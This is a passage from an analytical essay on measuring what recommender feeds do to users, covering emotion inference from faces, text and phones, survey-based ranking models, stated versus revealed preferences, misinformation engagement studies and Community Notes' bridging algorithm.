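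Choi and colleagues showed 148 Korean adults short clips chosen to make them joyful, anxious or sad, and compared each person's facial expressions with their own ratings of how they felt. The correlation was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and a non-significant 0.14 for sadness. Women's faces showed more joy than men's, although their ratings of joy did not differ significantly. A recommender that relied on smiles might therefore overestimate women's enjoyment relative to men's, or learn more from women's reactions than from men's.

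Smiles also indicate some pleasant feelings better than others. Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone with a camera and describe events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was distinctive of only eight, including amusement, excitement and triumph. Gratitude, hope, pride and interest had other distinctive movements, but the software detected none for awe, admiration or being moved. People often smiled when describing these other emotions too, but no more than they did across all 22, and the researchers describe the differences as small. Even so, a feed that promoted whatever made people smile would probably favour jokes over posts that left them grateful or absorbed.

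The last inference, from feeling to wellbeing, fails whenever what feels good differs from what makes a life good. For example, someone who learns that their father's care home is neglecting him will look unhappy, even if they very much wanted to know.

### What one smile is worth

A smile can be four times as common in happy moments as in others and still be weak evidence. Suppose a person is happy in 30% of moments, and smiles in 40% of the happy ones and 10% of the rest. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 moments:

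| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not happy | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The person smiles 190 times and is happy in 120 of those moments, or 63%. They are also happy in 180 moments when they don't smile, which is 60% of their 300 happy moments. The correlation between smiling and happiness in this table is 0.35, slightly higher than the averages in the two meta-analyses.

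Barrett and colleagues call the step from a smile to happiness a reverse inference. It requires the probability of happiness given a smile, which depends on how often the person is happy in the first place:

P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) / P(smile) = (0.4 × 0.3) / 0.19 = 0.63

If a depressed user is happy in only 10% of moments and smiles at the same rates as the first person, the chance that a smile means happiness falls to 31%. The detector is therefore least reliable for the people a platform would most want to notice. Its accuracy also depends on the setting. If the first person is among colleagues and smiles politely in 30% of the moments when they aren't happy, a smile means happiness only 36% of the time, barely more than the 30% one would guess without seeing their face.

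The same change could happen if a platform began to optimise for smiles. If the rate of smiling in unhappy moments rose from 10% to 30%, total smiles would increase from 190 to 330, and the platform would record a 74% improvement with no increase in happy moments.

Averaging over many viewers can help a platform tell which of two videos makes more people happy. Suppose one video makes 30% of viewers happy and another makes 40% happy. At the original rates, 19% of viewers will smile at the first and 22% at the second. With 10,000 viewers each, chance would typically shift that gap by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the platform could identify the better video with some confidence. But this works only if happiness and smiling are related in the same way for both videos. If the weaker video drew a few more smiles from people who weren't enjoying it, the ranking could reverse, and a larger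 audience would make the platform more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Counting happy words

Platforms already have a lot of text, and Facebook used it in a well-known experiment on mood and ranking. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. The system randomly left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group of users, and some containing negative words for another. Control groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

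People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest differences were only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is why the experiment needed so many people. Facebook had not asked for their specific consent, which caused a public outcry.

The researchers took this as evidence that emotions spread through the feed, but they never asked users how they felt. Users might have copied their friends' vocabulary, or thought it tactless to post holiday photos when everyone else seemed gloomy. Kramer and colleagues partly answered the point about copying by showing that hiding negative posts also made people use more positive words, which imitation alone doesn't easily explain. Tact might still explain it, though. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can slightly alter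 how people write, but much weaker evidence that it changed their mood.

Their measure was also crude. The program, LIWC, counted words from fixed lists, so "I'm not happy" added to the count of positive words. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into People's Subjective Experience of Emotion?* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) describes four studies that tested whether such counts reflect feelings. Young adults reported their feelings several times a day and gave access to their Facebook posts. Their feelings neither predicted nor followed from their use of emotion words. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how the writers had felt. Posts evidently contain information about mood that a word list misses, and a modern language model could probably recover some of it.

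As with faces, better methods for analysing text do well on averages. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared 1.53 billion tweets with telephone surveys of wellbeing in 1,208 American counties. Word lists gave inconsistent results because people in different regions use the same words differently, and removing three very common words noticeably improved their accuracy. Models trained on the survey data did much better, with correlations of up to 0.64. But they needed the surveys for training, and their results describe counties, not individual users. Users who scroll without posting also produce no text to analyse.

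### Phones and cameras

A phone produces data even when its owner writes nothing. *MoodScope* (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013) inferred the moods of 32 people from their calls, messages, browsing, app use and location. It reported 93% accuracy after two months of learning each person's habits. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) tried a similar approach with Dutch students. For the 27 who provided enough data, its models correctly predicted 55% to 76% of daily mood ratings. Simple benchmarks that used no phone data, including one that predicted each person's average mood every day, did significantly better.

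Most people's moods don't change much from one day to the next, so a method can appear accurate without detecting any change. But to judge its feed, a platform needs to detect whether an evening of scrolling left someone feeling better or worse than usual.

Results from small groups may also not hold elsewhere. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used location data to identify people with depression. They measured the chance that the model gives a depressed person a higher score than someone who isn't depressed, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.82 among 57 students but only 0.57 among 5,262 people across the United States. Students on one campus have similar timetables, which may make an unusual week easy to spot. In the wider population, a person who stays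 at home all day might be depressed, retired or working remotely.

Arapakis, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2009) built a video search tool that used viewers' facial expressions to estimate which videos were relevant to them and then suggested others, an approach they found promising. The largest tests come from advertising. *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (McDuff, el Kaliouby and colleagues, 2015) used over 12,000 webcam recordings of people's reactions to 170 advertisements. Facial responses predicted liking with a score of 0.85 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Detectable expressions were sparse, so people watching a screen alone seem to keep a fairly blank face most of the time.

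Both projects tested faces as a guide to relevance or liking, which are closer to what engagement and item-level surveys measure than to happiness. A smile at a funny advertisement is good evidence that someone liked it, but a platform could learn this without filming anyone by asking a sample of viewers.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images, voices and characteristic ways of moving. Since February 2025 it has banned their use on people at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, which take effect later than the ban. Whoever uses such a system must also tell the people exposed to it. The Act's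 preamble justifies these restrictions by citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified.

In principle, a platform could therefore legally use European users' cameras to infer whether they were enjoying themselves, as long as it met these duties and complied with data protection law. But the definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotion from someone's typing rhythm but not from the content of written text. A platform that estimated users' moods from their posts, likes and scrolling would probably not count as using emotion recognition, even if its estimates were more accurate than those made with a camera.

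The preamble also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A company could argue that its feed only counts people's smiles and does not infer their emotions. Regulators might well reject that argument, since a platform would have little reason to count smiles unless it took them as a sign of enjoyment. If they accepted it, the law would restrict a feed that maximised smiles less than one designed to infer whether the people smiling were happy.

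## Asking users what they value

A platform can ask people whether they valued a video instead of inferring it from their reactions. A question about one specific video or post is called an item-level survey. But people answer very few of these questions, and the platform needs a score for every post it might show.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

Facebook has worked on this problem for at least ten years. Zhang and Chen (2016) explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that likes, clicks, comments and shares don't always reveal what is most meaningful to people. Over a thousand people rated their experience for the company every day, and tens of thousands more rated stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. In 2019 Facebook began asking, "Is this post worth your time?" According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News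 Feed More Personal* (2019), the company looked in the answers for signs that someone would find a link worthwhile, then combined them with the type of post, who it came from and its engagement.

Survey answers are too rare to use directly. Suppose users view ten billion posts a day, the platform shows a question with one view in 100,000, and 5% of people respond (all invented figures). The platform gets 5,000 answers a day, or one for every two million views. It therefore trains a model on those answers to predict everyone else's.

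When someone gives a YouTube video one or two stars, or four or five, YouTube also asks why. It leaves some of the answers out of its model's training data so that it can check the model's predictions against them. Other signals vary in importance from person to person. If somebody shares every video they watch, including those they rate one star, the system learns to give their shares little weight.

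Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for short videos in more detail. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converts each answer to a yes or a no. A small model then learns to predict a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watch time and so on, along with features of the video and the user's behaviour. Facebook uses the predicted probability as another term in the value function, so that a high probability modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it.

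Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before to guess people's interests.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that users said yes to about 39% of the videos in the comparison. Picking videos at random would therefore have given a precision of about 39%, so the old rule was only a little better than chance.

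In a live test on more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and reduced low ratings by 6.84%. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure. This result is still useful because, in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Several platforms had told them, however, that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention.

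Such a system still relies on engagement as well as on what people say. Much of the model's input is engagement predictions, so it partly learns which mixture of likes, shares and watch time tends to go with a good answer. It can't detect something people value if that leaves no trace in their behaviour or in the features of the video. Meta also judged the new model a success partly because engagement rose. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, doubts that YouTube puts satisfaction first, despite the company's public emphasis on it.

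### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though it can do better in certain cases. Whether such a weak correlation is useful depends on how selective the feed can be.

Suppose predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation is r, posts with a prediction of x will have an average answer of r × x. The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the posts within it average about 1.75. A feed that shows only the tenth of posts with the highest predictions therefore raises the average answer by

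0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations

A perfect predictor would raise it by 1.75. The same assumptions give the chance that the feed has chosen badly.

| Correlation | Gain in average answer | Chosen posts that belong in the user's real top tenth | Chosen posts the user would rate below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 sd | 17% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 sd | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 1.75 sd | 100% | 0% |

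With a correlation of 0.2, the user would rate over a third of the posts in the feed below average. Yet 0.35 sd is a large gain for a ranking change, since most barely affect survey results. Surveys of what people think of the posts they see aren't directly comparable with surveys of how they feel about their lives, because answers to the first are much easier to change.

The calculation assumes that the platform ranks only by the predicted answer. In practice, the prediction is one of many terms in the ranking score, and it tends to vary little. A well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 makes predictions that vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. If answers usually differ from the average by about a star, most predictions will be within a fifth of a star of the average, and the term will hardly affect the order of the feed unless the platform gives it a large weight.

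On the other hand, the model's correlation with people's answers understates its correlation with what they think, because the answers are noisy. Suppose people rated the same posts twice and their two sets of answers correlated at only 0.5 (an invented figure). The model's correlation with their stable opinion would then be 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28, and the gain in that opinion would be about 0.5 standard deviations.

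Meta doesn't publish a correlation for its new survey model, but one can calculate it from the accuracy, precision and recall. It is about 0.41, compared with about 0.14 for the old rule. These are correlations between yes-or-no verdicts, so they aren't quite the same measure as the platform's 0.2, but they suggest that correlations above 0.2 are possible.

### Which question, and who answers it

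Small changes in a question's wording can produce quite different answers. Several workshop participants said that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. Researchers have long used the second kind of question because people may be more willing to admit to a feeling if they can attribute it to someone else.

It is also hard to get users to answer anything other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so a mildly diverting post can score as well as one the user will remember for years. YouTube once addressed this by making four of the five options favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This let viewers distinguish more finely among videos they liked.

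When a platform chooses a survey question, it also chooses which value to measure. A viewer who can't stop watching celebrity gossip might truthfully tell Meta that a gossip video matches their interests and tell YouTube that it deserves two stars. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, announced that Facebook would expand its use of surveys. The company began testing questions about whether people found posts inspirational, and let them decide what the word meant. Rappler reported that people had told Facebook that inspiring content might give them new ideas or change their thinking. A controversial post could also do this for some readers.

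Even a well-worded question gives misleading results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 500 viewers of a video were pleased and 500 were disappointed, but 10% of the pleased viewers answer the survey and only 4% of the disappointed ones do. The platform receives 50 positive answers and 20 negative ones and concludes that 71% of viewers were pleased. Surveying more people won't correct this bias if the response rates stay the same. If the platform knew those rates, it could count each positive answer ten times and each negative one 25 times, recovering the true 500 to 500 split.

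The platform has to estimate how likely each person was to answer, using what it knows about them. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* examines this problem in a large Google system that combines predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement. Meta also weights survey answers to correct for this bias. *USM* (2024) reports that a survey model designed to remove bias reduced user reports on a live platform by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling content inappropriate by 2.06%. But no such correction can fully work if disappointed people don't answer for reasons the data doesn't capture.

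A model may also predict users' answers well for one kind of content and badly for another. Several platforms had seen this, and one example from the workshop compared content about cats with content about politics. The platforms thought they might need to collect extra answers where the model was weak. There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile for politics. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted answer to "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

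### Buttons that few people press

User controls, such as "see less like this", let people state a preference whenever they like instead of waiting for a survey. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users actively used any control apart from following accounts. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that one reason is lack of awareness. Of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know about its "Not interested" button. Among those who did, 82.8% said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

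Those figures imply that nearly half of the sample had pressed the button at some point. That and the platforms' figure of a few percent can both be true, because someone who pressed a button once in 2021 has used it but isn't necessarily an active user of controls today.

People who don't change their settings may not be satisfied with them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes when they had to opt in, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Either figure alone could be mistaken for the share of people who prefer not to see like counts, yet the second is almost fifty times the first.

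Controls can still improve a feed for people who never use them. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used it to predict what others would dislike. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. But using one person's control to rank another person's feed gives people a reason to abuse it. Some Twitter users reported posts strategically to benefit themselves or a cause, and some platforms now cap how much such signals can count. A random survey is harder to abuse because users can't choose when to receive one.

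### Letting people choose the values

Surveys and buttons deal with one post at a time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead let people describe the feed they want in general terms, using the 19 values in Schwartz's scheme. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supported each value. Users had a slider for each value, which ran from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A post's total score was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's slider setting for that value. For example, if a user set caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scored 6 for caring and 2 for wealth would get 5 points.

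The language model labeled posts about as well as people do. Across about 4,500 posts, its labels were on average 0.95 points from the human consensus, while an individual person's were 1.07 points away.

In the first of two experiments, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers collected roughly 270 posts from each person's For You feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants then saw the top twenty posts beside X's own top twenty, without labels, and had to say which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting others.

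In the second experiment, 250 people received the sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Some people complained that they could move too few sliders, and some who could move all 19 found the choice overwhelming.

The order of the resulting feeds had almost nothing to do with X's, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. Shuffling the posts at random would also produce a figure near zero, so this result can't establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The comparison also leaves out posts that both rankings would have excluded, because every post had already passed X's engagement filter. The experiments show that people can tell a feed was built from their instructions, at least when the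 instructions are simple. They didn't test whether people would enjoy that feed more, use it for longer or be glad of it after a month.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, did ask people to compare feeds, but on a much smaller scale. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight more posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

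Twenty participants, aged 19 to 24, went on to an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers then showed participants the same posts ranked by their total engagement on Facebook. Participants considered their own feeds more satisfying. Those feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

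Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people who showed no conflict between stated and revealed preferences, so their study can't show how common the conflict is. They excluded only four people, but this is weak evidence that the conflict is nearly universal, because their criterion was easy to meet. They counted a conflict whenever someone engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that type of content one coin or none. Ten coins shared equally among eight posts come to 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an equal share and hardly a request to avoid that content.

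The imaginary users were meant to make participants less anxious about how their own choices looked. But people may choose more worthy reading for somebody else than they would want themselves after a long day at work. One participant liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of similar ones they didn't want, which is perhaps closer to the ordinary problem with feeds.

A better test would change people's real feeds in response to their own feedback and follow them long enough to observe the effects. Stray and Hadfield (2023) announced such a study in the WIRED article *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, with Meta, researchers from six universities and representatives of nonprofits as partners. Facebook would adjust the ranking for users who chose to take part, based on their feedback over several months. The article describes the plan but not its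 outcome, so it shows that a large platform was willing to try the approach but provides no evidence that it works. Volunteers may also be more reflective about their feeds than most people are.

### Are the answers truer than the clicks?

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect "true satisfaction", and makes maximising it the goal of the ranking. The assumption is convenient because engineers need something to treat as the right answer when they train a model. But answering a questionnaire is also behaviour, and a user may tap four stars in half a second just to dismiss the question.

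People may also give answers that make them look good. Other users don't see survey answers, which removes one reason to pretend, but people may still want to look good to the company or to themselves. The evidence that this distorts their answers about feeds is mixed. Kim and colleagues' participants favoured reputable news, which could reflect a wish to look respectable. Milli and colleagues' participants, however, didn't reject attacks on the other party, as people trying to appear civil presumably would have. Asking users how a post would affect other people reduces the pressure to look good, but their answers then reflect what they think of other people rather than what they value themselves.

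A second objection is that people can't foresee what they will value. This is a serious problem for sliders and coins, which ask people to choose before they have seen the feed. Someone may ask for more documentaries and then scroll past them all. A defender of revealed preference would say that this person never really wanted documentaries, while a defender of stated preference would say that they were tired and the feed offered something easier. A platform could learn more by showing more documentaries to a random half of the people who ask for them, and later asking both halves whether they are happy with how they spent their time. The objection is much weaker for questions about a video someone has just watched, because answering them requires no forecast.

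People may also ask only for content they agree with. Milli and colleagues found that stated preferences can favour a user's own political side. Kim and colleagues found that participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, and suggest that stated preferences needn't create echo chambers. That is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the 15 posts to include a range of political views, and participants were designing a feed for somebody else after thinking aloud about what an ideal one should contain. Few people think about their own feeds that way. The wording of the question probably matters too, because people asked whether a post matches their interests have little reason to give a high rating to an argument they dislike, but they might if asked whether they learned something from it.

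One reply to these objections is to ask later, when the first reaction has passed. RTTNews' *Facebook to Ask New Questions About Content You Find Valuable* quotes Gupta defending Facebook's surveys partly on the ground that they largely take place outside the immediate reaction to a post. Waiting until the next visit gives people more time to notice that they got nothing from an evening of scrolling. One platform at the workshop recommended questions about a whole session as a compromise between asking about one post and asking about someone's life. But by the next day people will have forgotten most of the posts, and a platform can't easily trace an answer about the whole session to particular ones.

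Another approach is to infer what users value from when they return, instead of asking them. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues assume that content that gratifies an impulse sharply raises the chance of another visit but only briefly, while content with real value has a lasting effect. The name comes from the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

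Suppose a cliffhanger adds visits at a rate of 0.5 a day at first, and the effect halves every day. A lesson on repairing a bicycle adds only 0.05 a day, but that effect takes 20 days to halve. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Extra visits in the first day | Extra visits in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Repair lesson | 0.05 | 1.44 |

A platform that looked only at the first day would prefer the cliffhanger by about seven to one, although the lesson eventually brings back twice as many visits. Ordinary retention figures would count both kinds of visit. Agarwal and colleagues try to separate them so that a system can rank by the slow effect alone. They prove this is possible with enough data if their model is right, and demonstrate it on artificial data.

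The method avoids flattering answers and doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. But it assumes that whatever brings people back for a long time is good for them, when habit or the fear of missing out can also bring them back for months. Asking users is still the simplest way to distinguish these from real value.

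## Measuring truthfulness, in posts and in beliefs

Asking users what they think works less well for measuring truth than for measuring satisfaction, because someone who believes a false claim can't report the mistake. A platform that wants a truthful feed needs other evidence. It also has to decide whether it wants accurate posts, truthful sources, readers with accurate beliefs, or a whole public that finds and corrects its errors, since it can achieve one of these without the others.

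### Two posts that separate the four

Suppose a respected newspaper accurately reports that a healthy man died two days after a vaccination, and many readers conclude that the vaccine killed him. If ten million healthy adults have the injection and 0.1% of such people die in an ordinary year, about 55 of them will die within two days of it by coincidence. The report is true, but what readers take from it may well be false. Now suppose a satirical website announces a new tax on Mondays, and every reader gets the joke. (Both cases are invented.)

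| What one measures | Vaccine report | Monday tax |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the post | Good | Bad |
| Reliability of the source | Good | Bad |
| Accuracy of readers' beliefs | Bad | Good |
| Correction of errors by the public | Depends on whether an explanation reaches the readers | No error to correct |

A platform that judged only posts and sources would promote the vaccine report and demote the joke, although only the vaccine report misled anybody.

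The last row of the table is the hardest to measure because it concerns people as a group. In *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that individual citizens are biased and often know little about politics, but reason better collectively because each is good at seeing the flaws in other people's arguments. He thinks the worst harm from social media is that it gives publics a distorted collective understanding, and that false beliefs in individuals are a lesser problem. A platform could count how many people who saw a false claim later saw a correction, and how quickly, but that would only partly capture what Farrell means.

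### Lower-quality news gets slightly more engagement

The largest recent study of engagement and reliability measures reliability by source. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over 10 million posts from January 2024 that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They scored each site from 0 to 1 using ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, then compared posts by the same user, so the size of a person's following can't explain the results.

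On all seven platforms, a user's posts received more likes and reshares when they linked to less reliable sites. The difference between the lowest-rated and highest-rated sites was about 7%. The effect of political slant varied by platform, with news doing better where its slant matched the platform's.

Ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so users themselves seem to prefer something about the less reliable posts. On X, the only platform with data on views, the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. Popular high-quality outlets such as the *New York Times* got unusually little engagement, which contributed more to the result than any special success of low-quality sites. Paywalls didn't explain it.

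Reliable news was nevertheless far more common and received far more engagement in total. The study is also observational, covers one month, and leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

People who work on ranking report a similar pattern inside companies. Many participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had found that content with higher quality scores tended to get less engagement, especially if it was about politics or health. In a 2020 Facebook analysis, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach than if it was an average post.

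But such correlations are easy to misread when they come only from posts a feed chose to show. Suppose a feed shows a post only if its scores for quality and predicted engagement add up to at least 10. A post with a quality score of 2 needs an engagement score of at least 8, while a post with a quality score of 8 needs only 2. Among the posts users see, the bad ones will look more engaging even if quality and engagement are unrelated across all candidate posts. Mosleh and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they collected posts whether or not a feed had promoted them.

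*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), by Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others, offers one reason why unreliable news spreads. When asked which headlines were accurate, people distinguished true from false fairly well, but truth had much less influence on what they said they would share. The researchers concluded that people often share without thinking about accuracy. In a field experiment, asking Twitter users to judge the accuracy of a single headline slightly improved the quality of the sources they shared afterwards. If the researchers are right, a share isn't even good evidence that the sharer believes the post.

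In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio present a mathematical model of ranking in which visible posts gain engagement, which makes them more visible. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares spreads more misinformation.

### Few people see much of it

Ceren Budak and others argued in *Nature* in 2024 that the public debate exaggerates the problem. They read the evidence as showing that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who often look for it. Reliable news dominates in the data of Mosleh and colleagues, which fits the claim that most people see little such content.

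Two publications support the argument. AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) reports an experiment that reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. The reduction had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or political polarization, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) used two large American panels with records of participants' online activity and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

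If untrustworthy sources supply 3% of what a typical user sees (an invented figure), cutting them by 70% changes about two posts in a hundred, which is unlikely to transform anyone's beliefs. Low exposure is a weaker explanation for the result among heavy consumers. That result is evidence against the idea that showing them fewer posts from these sources would quickly change what they think.

But the experiment sorted content by source, so it would have left the vaccine report in place. It also changed what some people saw without changing what others around them saw or how people posted. The findings are good evidence that untrustworthy sources on social media have small direct effects on the average user's beliefs over a few months, but weaker evidence about misleading content from reliable sources or how a small, highly motivated group might act on its false beliefs.

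### Fact-checks, source ratings and crowds

Platforms mostly use three proxies for truth. One is professional fact-checking, in which somebody investigates a claim and publishes the evidence. This comes closest to measuring whether a post is true, but it takes time, and most claims never get checked. Fact-checkers also choose claims that are important or controversial, so the true claims they confirm aren't typical of all true claims. Many people also distrust the verdicts. A survey cited in Twitter's research found that about 70% of Republicans expect fact-checkers to favour one side.

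Source ratings are much faster, since every link to a rated site gets a score immediately. But they give the same score to everything a site publishes, so a careless article in a good newspaper counts as reliable, and so does the vaccine report. Rumble, where many people upload videos, has a single rating in the data that Mosleh and colleagues used. A rumour posted without a link has no rating. The ratings don't seem to depend much on the experts' politics, though, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sites in nearly the same way.

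A platform can also ask a crowd whether individual posts are true. One experiment found that the judgements of small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. Other research suggests that even well-informed crowds do worse than professionals. On a real platform the crowd also isn't balanced, because people choose what to rate. Early contributors to Twitter's crowd system, for example, mainly checked posts by their political opponents. The result of a simple vote would therefore depend heavily on who chose to take part.

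### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter began testing its crowd system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and X now calls it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly under the post only if it scores highly enough. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* lists reasons besides outright falsehood that contributors can select on the form, including missing context, outdated information and satire that people might take as fact, so contributors could put a note on the vaccine report.

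At first, a note needed at least 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. It is an example of bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. The system predicts the rating that each rater would give each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

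predicted rating = μ + (rater's leniency) + (note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. Leniency is how much more generous one rater is than others. The product at the end is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's helpfulness is the approval that these terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

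The system starts with only the ratings, without being told who is liberal or conservative, and searches for the numbers that make its predictions match those ratings as closely as possible. It assigns similar viewpoints to raters who keep agreeing with each other. But the data are very sparse. In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters gave about 160,000 ratings to 15,368 notes, or about 0.14% of the ratings they could have given.

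A made-up example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1, 10% have a viewpoint of −1, and μ and every rater's leniency are zero. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.1. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.9.

| | Rating from the 90% | Rating from the 10% | Average rating | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
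| Note B | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

(The formula can give predictions below 0 or above 1. A prediction of −0.8 can be read as an emphatic "not helpful".) Note B has the higher average because the majority love it. Under the original rule, note B would probably have appeared, since about 90% of raters would call it helpful, while note A would have failed with about 58%. The new method ranks note A higher. If the two camps were the same size, the average ratings would be 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, which are their helpfulness scores. The method therefore estimates how a balanced crowd would rate a note, even when one camp is larger.

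Community Notes calculates the viewpoint term in order to remove it. Ordinary recommenders use similar mathematics but keep the term, so a personalised feed would show note B to the 90% because they would enjoy it.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on representative samples of its users. People from different political groups found the selected notes more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule. Readers who saw a note were also less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and the reduction was about as large as in recent studies of professional fact-checks.

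The researchers found that asking whether a tweet was accurate missed much of this benefit. For example, a reader who sees a note about coincidental deaths on the vaccine report should still call the report accurate, because it is, but may stop believing that the vaccine killed the man. Researchers would detect that change only if they asked whether the vaccine killed him.

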